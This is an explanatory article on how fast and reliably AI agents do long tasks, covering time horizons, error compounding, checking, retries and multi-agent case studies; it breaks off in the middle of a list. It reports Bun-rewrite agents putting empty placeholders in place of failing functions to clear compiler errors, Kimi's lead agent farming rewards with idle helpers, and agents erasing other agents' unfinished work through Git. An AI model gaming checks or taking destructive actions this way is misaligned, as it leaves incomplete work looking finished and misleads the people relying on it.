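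Some waits depend much more on the world than on software. A training run updates a model's weights many times, and each update starts from the result of the one before. More chips can make each update faster, but only up to a point. A cell culture may need a night to grow, however quickly an agent planned the experiment. A customer who gets a question at midnight will probably not answer until morning.

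### Waits that people share

People wait for tests, training runs and cell cultures too. In the earlier example of a 60-minute job, an agent did the 54 minutes of thinking and typing 50 times as fast as a person, and both waited 6 minutes for programs. The table adds two longer waits:

| Shared wait | Person | Agent | Agent's speedup | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes of tests | 1 h | 7 min | 8.5 | 53 min |
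| 6-hour training run | 6 h 54 min | 6 h 1 min | 1.15 | 53 min |
| 16-hour cell culture | 16 h 54 min | 16 h 1 min | 1.06 | 53 min |

The agent saves 53 minutes in every case. A shared wait caps how many times faster the agent can be, but it does not reduce the time saved.

Waits that only the agent faces reduce the time it saves. If the agent in the first row also needs 3 minutes to start its environment and 2 minutes for approvals, it takes about 12 minutes instead of 7. It then saves 48 minutes and is only 5 times as fast as the person. A website that admits people but blocks automated visitors can have the same effect, or stop the agent altogether.

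People also narrow the gap by working while they wait, such as by reading the next file while the tests run. If the person in the first row filled all 6 minutes of waiting this way, the job would take 54 minutes, and the agent would be 7.6 times as fast instead of 8.5. Agents can use waiting time too. Bai and colleagues mention a system called IdleSpec, in which the model drafts possible plans during a wait to improve accuracy rather than shorten the wait.

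Very long waits favour agents for a different reason: they can work at night. Suppose a researcher works from nine to five and has to study the result of each 6-hour training run for 54 minutes before choosing the next. The first run of the day ends just before 4 pm. The second ends shortly before 11 pm, and the researcher sees its result the next morning. The researcher therefore completes two runs a day, while an agent that thinks 50 times as fast can complete about four. An agent that thought no faster than the researcher would still complete about three and a half, so most of this advantage comes from working around the clock.

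With waits this long, choosing the right run matters more than choosing it quickly. Each unnecessary training run adds six hours, almost seven times the time the agent saves by thinking 50 times faster.

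## How errors add up over many steps

An agent that trains a model with a wrong setting has to train it again, which in the earlier example costs another six hours. Agents rarely go wrong on any single step, but a long job gives them many chances to. The AI researcher Yann LeCun described the problem in 2023, in a talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (an LLM is a large language model). If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job, its chance of getting through n steps is

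pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 37% of jobs with 100 steps and fewer than 1% of jobs with 500. A step can be a token, a tool call or a whole turn, as long as the success rate and the number of steps use the same unit.

### One formula, two conclusions

Setting pⁿ equal to a desired success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest job the model can do at that rate:

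n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

LeCun concluded that models of this kind cannot be trusted with long outputs. Akshit Sinha and colleagues use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to reach a much more hopeful conclusion. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest feasible job ten times as long, even though the improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps. LeCun and Sinha's team disagree about how quickly accuracy per step will improve.

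The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the job and that the model never repairs a mistake, but neither has to be true. In the delivery bug example, a failing test showed the agent that its change was incomplete, and the agent lost one turn instead of the whole job.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays the same over many steps, using a task that needs almost no thought. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. The model had the plan and all the facts it needed, so it could go wrong only in carrying out the plan.

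All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give that result. A model that stayed almost perfect should go much longer without a mistake, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have fallen over the run.

The decline could come from context rot, because the text grows with every turn, or from the model's own mistakes, which stay in the text. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model had added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

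When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect on turn 100, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. The more errors the researchers planted in the history, the more new errors the models made, including the largest ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a list full of wrong sums will probably continue with another wrong sum.

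Models that write a chain of thought before each answer did much better. Qwen3 models that did this were as accurate on turn 100 as before, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct results. Another is that the software removes old chains of thought, so the model works out each turn afresh. Removing earlier turns from the context also helped models that did not reason first, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Most current agents reason before they act, so self-conditioning probably harms them less than it harmed the models that answered directly.

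In another test, the models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, none could handle more than six at 80% accuracy. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. According to the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 additions and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900, a difference that a test of single additions would hardly have shown.

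These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably complete more steps. An agent with tools could also use a program to do the sum, so the experiment is more relevant to long chains of small judgements, though those are harder to score.

### Half-lives

Most real jobs have no obvious number of steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its researchers estimate the human time for each task, run the agent on all the tasks and fit a curve to its success rate. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Because this length refers only to human time, an agent with a ten-hour horizon may need much less than ten hours to do a ten-hour task.

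The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, given that it has not failed already. Survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail, calls this chance the hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate and a 50% horizon of H, the success rate on a task of length t is:

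S(t) = 0.5^(t/H)

This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. It also describes radioactive decay, with H as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which is close to a third given how noisy the data are.

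Human success rates did not fit the formula. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the formula gives a success rate of 0.4%. Ord gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours, so the gap is larger than in his essay. He suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may be misleading because it combines people of different ability.

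### A hazard rate that falls

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a slightly more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

The hazard rate is constant when k is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on when k is less than 1. In the second case, an agent that has survived the early part becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every language model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and a k of about 0.37 for people.

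The result persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate in February 2026. He puts the typical agent at about 0.6. The choice of k makes a large difference to tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon:

| Task length | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
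| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times as long | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times as long | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on long tasks and worse on short ones. Hamilton suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. Larger models had a lower hazard rate at every point, but their k was no closer to the human value. The estimates are uncertain, especially for older models that failed almost immediately.

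A falling hazard rate does not prove that agents recover from mistakes, because the analysis compares short tasks with long ones and does not follow an agent through a single task. Ord had already pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling rate. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It would complete 73% of one-hour tasks, 36% of eight-hour tasks and 34% of nine-hour tasks. The agent loses 27% of its successes over the first hour of task length and only about 5% over the ninth, although neither half-life changes.

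The human figure has the same weakness, and it also combines people of different ability. The gap between 0.6 and 0.37 may therefore come partly from how METR collected the data.

Other evidence suggests that agents have become better at recovering from errors. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

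### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised may need it to succeed 99% of the time. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has a 99% horizon of about five and a half minutes if k is 0.9, or about 31 seconds if k is 0.6. Both values of k are within Hamilton's range for leading models.

METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which predicts higher success rates on short tasks. Ord notes that its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Neither curve clearly fits the data better. In Hamilton's comparison, each was the better fit for seven models. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers the 99% horizon very uncertain.

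The curves nearly coincide between success rates of 20% and 80%, where most of the information is. They separate only where failures are very rare, and measuring rare failures takes a huge number of tests. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at a failure rate of about one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228.

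The human curve is another reason for caution about short tasks. According to the table, people with a 50% horizon of ten hours would fail a quarter of one-hour tasks. If the curve held for even shorter tasks, their 99% horizon would be less than half a second. That is implausible for a competent programmer, so at least one end of the curve is probably wrong.

### Current time horizons

In February 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes. The 50% horizon is about 15 times as long as the earlier figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the 80% horizon is only about 4 times as long. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements.

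The gap between 14.5 hours and 63 minutes is also wider than the simple models predict. A constant hazard rate would give an 80% horizon of 4.7 hours, and a k of 0.6 would give 2.2 hours. Ord had noticed a similar discrepancy for Claude Opus 4.5 and expected its k to be closer to the human value, but Hamilton estimated that it was close to the other agents' values. Ord is puzzled by this and thinks noise may be responsible.

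METR (2026) revised its method in March, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and also lowered most of their 80% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon may therefore be nearer 12 hours than 14.5. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours and warns that measurements above that are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, which is too few to measure the exact horizon of a model that completes most of them.

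The human times are estimates too. METR believes correcting for errors in them might shorten the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30% and lengthen 80% horizons by about 20%. It cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% in the 50% horizons.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task. If it succeeds 95% of the time on the easier half of one-hour tasks and 40% on the harder half, its average success rate is 67.5%. To reach 80% on a task picked at random, it would need much shorter tasks. The tenfold figure is one analyst's estimate, but the average matters more than the typical task to someone who gives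 an agent a mixed list of jobs.

These horizons mostly describe software and research tasks. METR (2026) notes that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

### Failures that are not independent

All of these formulas treat a run as a series of separate risks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports several results that contradict this. One study detected warning signs in the work of coding agents before they failed. Another found that failures cluster in the stage after the agent has located the right code.

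The clearest case is Vending-Bench, which tests how well an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it went off course, fell into a loop of increasingly useless behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context window was.

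An average success rate hides this pattern. If an agent does well in 80% of its runs and collapses in the rest, a formula based on steady decay would describe neither group. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that assuming errors are independent is a useful starting point and that the field has no tested general theory to replace that assumption.

The pattern has a practical advantage if a harness can detect a collapse early. If a ten-hour run goes off course after two hours, a harness that detects this and restarts the run immediately saves eight hours compared with one that waits until the end. But restarting on a false alarm throws away good work, and nobody can yet reliably predict which runs will collapse.

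### Catching errors on the way

Suppose a check catches a share c of an agent's mistakes and the agent repairs them. The rate of uncorrected errors per step falls from 1 − p to

(1 − p) × (1 − c)

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a check catches 90% of its mistakes, one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, instead of one in 100. The agent then has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step job, whereas without the check it has the same chance on a 69-step job. Catching 90% of mistakes raises the success rate as much as making 90% fewer, although each repair takes time.

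The quality of the check matters a great deal. *The Horizon Gap* reports studies in which models that simply reread their reasoning did not reliably improve it and sometimes made it worse. In one comparison of three models, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of the questions correctly and repaired 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly but repaired only 16.7% of its errors. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are deeper. If so, this kind of checking may become less useful as models improve.

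Checks that bring in outside evidence work better. A test suite runs the code, so it can reveal a mistake that the model would overlook however often it reread its work. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, apply the same idea to long tasks of many kinds. Their harness works in rounds:

1. A manager, which cannot touch the computer, picks the next subtask and sets conditions for its completion.
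2. An executor does the subtask in a fresh context, without the full history of earlier rounds.
3. An auditor inspects the files and programs with read-only tools and reports what the executor really completed.
4. The manager updates its record using the audit and chooses the next subtask.

With the Qwen 3.7-Plus model, the harness raised the share of tasks completed from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, whose tasks combine several kinds of software. The share rose from 69.7% to 77.2% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, it rose from 2.8% to only 8.3%, so auditing cannot make up for everything a model can't do. The added reliability also comes with a longer critical path, because the auditor has to wait for the executor and the manager has to wait for the auditor.

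### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used an extreme degree of checking to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that makes one error in 1,000 moves would make about a thousand errors over that many moves.

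For every move, MAKER asks the small model GPT-4.1 mini the same question several times:

1. Each request contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It contains nothing else from the history.
2. The model gives the next move and the resulting position.
3. The software discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, since such answers are more often wrong.
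4. The remaining answers count as votes. The software accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of every other.

If each vote is right with probability p, there is only one wrong alternative and the required lead is d votes, the chance of accepting the right answer is:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

With p = 0.999 and d = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which adds up to a risk of about 0.1% over the whole puzzle. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer job needs only slightly more votes per step. But if the model is more likely to be wrong than right on some step, voting makes a wrong answer on that step even more likely.

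MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake, although some individual votes were wrong. These errors were not entirely independent. The first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the shared errors.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the position of the disks contains everything the model needs for the next move. Only one answer is right under that strategy, so the software can count votes by checking whether answers match. By contrast, an agent fixing a bug has to work out the plan as it goes, a relevant fact may be anywhere in the project, and two correct edits may have almost no words in common.

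Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether a language model could carry out a very long series of instructions, not whether it could find a plan. Their result is good evidence that errors need not accumulate when someone can divide a job into small, checkable steps, but we can learn little from it about jobs that nobody knows how to divide.

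The votes on one move can run at the same time, so they add little to the elapsed time. But each move depends on the one before it, so at one second per move, the whole solution would take 12 days.

### The time cost of retrying

When an agent fails, it can start again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, attempts are independent, and the failure becomes visible only at the end. The expected number of attempts E includes the first one and, with probability 1 − s, a complete new start:

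E = 1 + (1 − s) × E, which gives E = 1/s

An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and one that succeeds 5% of the time needs 20. This can cancel a large advantage in speed. Suppose each attempt takes an agent a tenth of the time a person needs, and the person always succeeds the first time. On a task four times as long as the agent's 50% horizon, the three values of k give:

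| Shape of the success curve | Success rate | Expected attempts | Agent's speed relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 6% | 16 | 0.6 times |
| k = 0.6 | 20% | 4.9 | 2 times |
| k = 0.37 | 31% | 3.2 | 3.1 times |

If the hazard rate is constant, the agent takes longer to finish than the person, even though it works ten times as fast, whereas if k is 0.6, it finishes in half the person's time. The dispute about the shape of the curve therefore matters to anyone who gives agents long tasks.

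The calculation is probably too optimistic, because attempts at the same task are rarely independent. An agent that succeeds half the time may have an even chance on every task, in which case it needs two attempts on average. Or it may always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others, however often it tries. Real agents are likely somewhere in between.

Checkpoints, which are saved states that the agent can return to, make failure much cheaper. Suppose a job has ten stages of 10 minutes each, and each stage succeeds 90% of the time. The whole job succeeds only 35% of the time. If a one-minute check at the end is the only one, the agent needs on average

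101 minutes ÷ 0.35 ≈ 290 minutes

If it checks after every stage and repeats only the stage that failed, it needs

10 × 11 minutes ÷ 0.9 ≈ 122 minutes

Adding nine checks more than halves the time. In this example, the checks would save time unless each took more than about 21 minutes, twice as long as the stage itself. The calculation assumes that a check catches every error and that the agent can undo a failed stage, which is possible when it can restore a file from a saved copy but not when it has already emailed a customer.

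Testing a repair can take much longer than making it. One more mistake in the delivery bug example would have added 7 seconds of reading and writing and 42 seconds of testing. If there is no automatic test, a person may have to check the work, which usually takes much longer.

An agent's owner can also start all the attempts at once. With a success rate of 6.25%, 16 simultaneous attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success in the time one attempt takes. Reaching a 95% chance takes 47 attempts, all of which use computing power. Running the attempts simultaneously saves time only if a reliable check can find the successful one. The attempts also need to fail for different reasons, and copies of the same model often fail for the same reasons.

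## Splitting the work among many agents

Instead of having many copies of an agent attempt the same task, a company can give each copy a different part of the job.

### A lead agent and its helpers

In a common arrangement, one agent leads and the others help:

1. The lead agent reads the task and splits it into parts that do not depend on one another.
2. The harness starts a helper for each part, with its own context window and instructions from the lead.
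3. The helpers work at the same time, and each returns a report or a changed file.
4. The lead merges the results, checks that they fit together, and either finishes or hands out another round of work.

Suppose the online shop wants to accept Swiss francs. Planning the change takes an agent 10 minutes. Four parts can then proceed in parallel: the checkout (30 minutes), invoices (20), product pages (20) and emails (10). Merging and testing everything takes another 20 minutes. The critical path runs through planning, the checkout, and merging and testing, and takes 60 minutes.

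| Agents working on the four parts | Elapsed time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 110 min |
| 2 | 70 min |
| 3 | 60 min |
| 100 | 60 min |

With three agents, one does the checkout, one the invoices and emails, and one the product pages. A fourth agent saves no time unless someone finds a way to split the checkout. The checkout doesn't limit the total amount of work agents can do, because a thousand agents could each make this change for a different shop in the same 110 minutes.

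This example leaves out the time the lead spends on each helper. Suppose a job contains W minutes of perfectly divisible work, and the lead needs c minutes per helper to write instructions and read the report. With n helpers, the job takes

T = W/n + c × n

The first term falls as the team grows and the second rises, so T is lowest when n = √(W/c). For 600 minutes of work and 1.5 minutes per helper, the fastest team has 20 helpers and finishes in 60 minutes. Forty helpers would take 75 minutes, the same as ten. Assistant leads could share the lead's work, but each layer adds a wait and a summary that may omit something.

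*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a similar turning point in token use. (The title refers to Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which argues that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.) On application-development tasks, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose with more. The study didn't measure speed or progress, so eight agents may not be the fastest team.

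### Counting critical steps

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to lead a team of helpers, which it calls an agent swarm. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), measures the length of a job in critical steps:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (the lead's steps + the slowest helper's steps)

If the lead takes one step to start three helpers that take 20, 35 and 50 steps, the stage counts as 51 critical steps, although the agents took 106 in total. Splitting the 50-step part into two parts of 25 would cut the stage to 36 critical steps.

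A model that can delegate does not necessarily learn to do so. Moonshot found that the lead agent tended to fall back on doing everything itself, which the company calls serial collapse. A reward for starting helpers counteracts this, but the lead agent can then collect rewards by starting helpers with nothing useful to do. Moonshot therefore added a reward for completed subtasks and gradually reduced both rewards to zero, so that by the end of training the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

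On WideSearch, a set of tasks that require collecting many facts from the web, the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The advantage grew with the target quality, because the single agent had to look up more items one after another. These tasks are close to ideal for helpers because the items rarely depend on each other.

The swarm also raised accuracy on BrowseComp, the benchmark of questions with hard-to-find answers, from 60.6% to 78.4%. Most of this gain may have come from better use of memory, since a single agent that could clear its context and carry on scored 74.9%.

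The comparison also let the swarm do more work. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, the lead agent could take up to 15 steps on BrowseComp and each helper up to 100. A swarm can have as many as 100 helpers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

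Larger swarms do not seem to have saved more time. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a later version with up to 300 helpers and reports the same range of 3 to 4.5. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models lead helpers, found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most helpers running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Helpers that repeat one another's work or wait for one another count as running in parallel but do not help finish the job sooner.

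### The same budget for one agent or several

A fairer test gives one agent and a team the same amount of computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 such comparisons with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They matched the maximum number of iterations, so each member of a team got fewer than an agent working alone. The teams had up to four agents and followed one of four designs:

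- independent agents, whose answers a program joined together without comparing them;
- a lead with helpers;
- peers who debated in rounds;
- a hybrid, in which helpers with a lead could also talk to each other.

The table gives average success rates:

| Task | One agent | Lead with helpers | Best reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (lead) |
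| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (peers) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (peers) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

Financial analysis gained the most because it divides naturally into separate tasks. In assessing a merger, one helper can read the regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. A single agent did these tasks one at a time and covered none of them in enough depth.

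In PlanCraft, each action changes the materials available for the next. A single agent built a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone on the grid and crafting the wall. A team with a lead assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Their messages to each other used computation that the agents needed for reasoning. Extra agents could not have shortened the sequence, just as extra processors do little for a problem with no efficient parallel solution.

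The budgets were less equal than they sound. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. The study also compares success rates, not elapsed times, so a team that solved slightly fewer software bugs could still have been faster. Some differences are tiny: on SWE-bench Verified, each of eight models tried only 20 tasks, and one agent and the hybrid team differed by fewer than two tasks out of 160.

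Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On Workbench, however, a team of peer agents improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The statistical model behind the threshold correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. If the threshold is roughly right, better models will make teams less useful on today's tasks. Teams may still help on harder tasks that divide well.

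### How errors pass between agents

Suppose a helper misreads the shop's code and reports that all prices are in euros, although some are in cents. The lead sees only the report and passes the mistake on to the helpers working on invoices and emails. A single agent doing all the work might notice the mistake later because the code would still be in its context window.

Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work such coordination failures caused, on a scale where a single agent scores 1. Independent agents scored 17.2, peers 7.8, the hybrid 5.1 and a lead with helpers 4.4. A lead can catch some mistakes by inspecting each result before combining it, while nobody inspects the work of independent agents.

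These figures, including the 17-fold one for independent agents, come from an analysis of the tokens the agents used, not a count of wrong answers. The teams failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. After Kim and colleagues accounted for other drawbacks of coordination, the spread of errors had no statistically significant effect on success. Wasted effort seems to have harmed these teams more than false information did.

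### Sixteen agents and one bug

Larger projects can run out of separate tasks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler without a lead agent. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git made the second one choose another. When an agent finished its task, it merged its changes with everyone else's, and the harness started a new session.

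At first the job was easy to divide. The test suites contained many failing tests, and each agent took a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program.

Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Running 16 agents no longer helped, because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

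Carlini divided the work again with the help of GCC, an established compiler that already handled the kernel correctly:

1. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that the new compiler had handled.
3. If the kernel failed, the harness compiled some of those files with GCC as well, to narrow down the search.
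4. Each agent could now look for different bugs in different files.

Some files worked separately but failed together, so finding those pairs took a further round of tests.

The kernel had looked like a single serial task because a failed build did not show which files were responsible. A better test uncovered many separate bugs that the agents could fix at the same time. But Carlini, not the agents, designed this test, and it required a working compiler for comparison. A team building something new would have no such reference.

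The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux for three processor families, although it relies on GCC for one start-up stage on one of them. According to Willison (2026), the compiler engineer Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. However, the programs the compiler produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Near the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke parts that already worked.

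The 16 agents wrote 140 million tokens. If all of them ran for the full two weeks, each averaged about 7 tokens a second, roughly a seventh of Claude Opus 5's standard speed, so they must have spent most of the time on other work, such as reading or running tests. Carlini noticed that an agent left alone would spend hours running tests, and added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

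*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an even larger project. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in the language Zig. By 2026 Bun had grown to 535,496 lines, and its developers kept finding memory-management bugs. Rust's compiler catches many such bugs before a program can run. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite Bun in Rust. Claude agents did it in 11 days in May 2026, using about 50 automated workflows that Sumner supervised. Sumner has an interest in the result, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and supplied an early version of Claude Fable 5 for the job.

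Several features of the job made it easy to divide:

- The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do. It consisted of 1,448 files, and an agent could translate one without waiting for the others.
- Sumner settled the main conventions first. After about three hours of discussion, Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and agents then worked out how long the program had to keep each piece of data in memory. Later agents could follow these documents without consulting one another.
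- The tests were in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests worked for both versions.
- Rust's compiler produced about 16,000 error messages, which the workflow sorted by part of the program and shared out among 64 agents.

For each change, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for bugs in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

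The agents still interfered with one another. About two minutes into the full translation, some of them ran Git commands that put aside or erased other agents' unfinished work. Xu and colleagues count such conflicts among the core problems of using tools in parallel. Giving every agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the dangerous commands and set up four copies with 16 agents on each. Even then, one slow file search could make every agent that needed the disk wait for minutes.

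At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, they could have written the million lines they added in about 13 hours, a twentieth of the 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went into making the program start and pass its tests.

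This last stage was harder to speed up because the agents had to fix one set of failures before they could see what failed next. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Fixing the rest on Linux took another day and a half, and Windows took longer.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and correcting their instructions. At one point the agents were substituting empty placeholders for functions that did not compile, which removed the error messages but left the program incomplete. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long justification, and the problem stopped within hours. One engineer could supervise 64 agents because each correction reached all of them.

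There is some outside evidence that the new version works. Sumner says Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used it since June. Willison checked his own copy of Claude Code in July and found a Bun version number that had not yet been officially released.

### A ceiling on parallel research

Carlini had a finished compiler to compare with, and Sumner had a finished program to translate. Researchers usually have neither. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, examines how much they can gain from extra workers. A second robot factory can double the output of robots, but a second research team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. As Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues, the speed of research depends on whichever is scarcer:

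effective research = the smaller of (research effort, capacity to use effort in parallel)

The capacity comes from what Trammell calls parallelization technology, which includes anything that helps researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. He gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. Carlini's test with GCC also fits the definition, because it raised the number of agents that could usefully work on the kernel.

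Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 automated researchers and can make good use of 5,000. The number of researchers then grows tenfold every year, while the capacity to use them doubles:

| Year | Researchers available | Researchers it can use | Effective researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

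Someone who looked only at the first year would expect effective research to keep growing tenfold. Trammell thinks past data can mislead in the same way. Researchers have usually been scarcer than the means to coordinate them, so past growth is little help in estimating the ceiling.

The ceiling matters most for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, the improved research produces better systems, and progress keeps accelerating. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

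1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the standard forecast holds.
2. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
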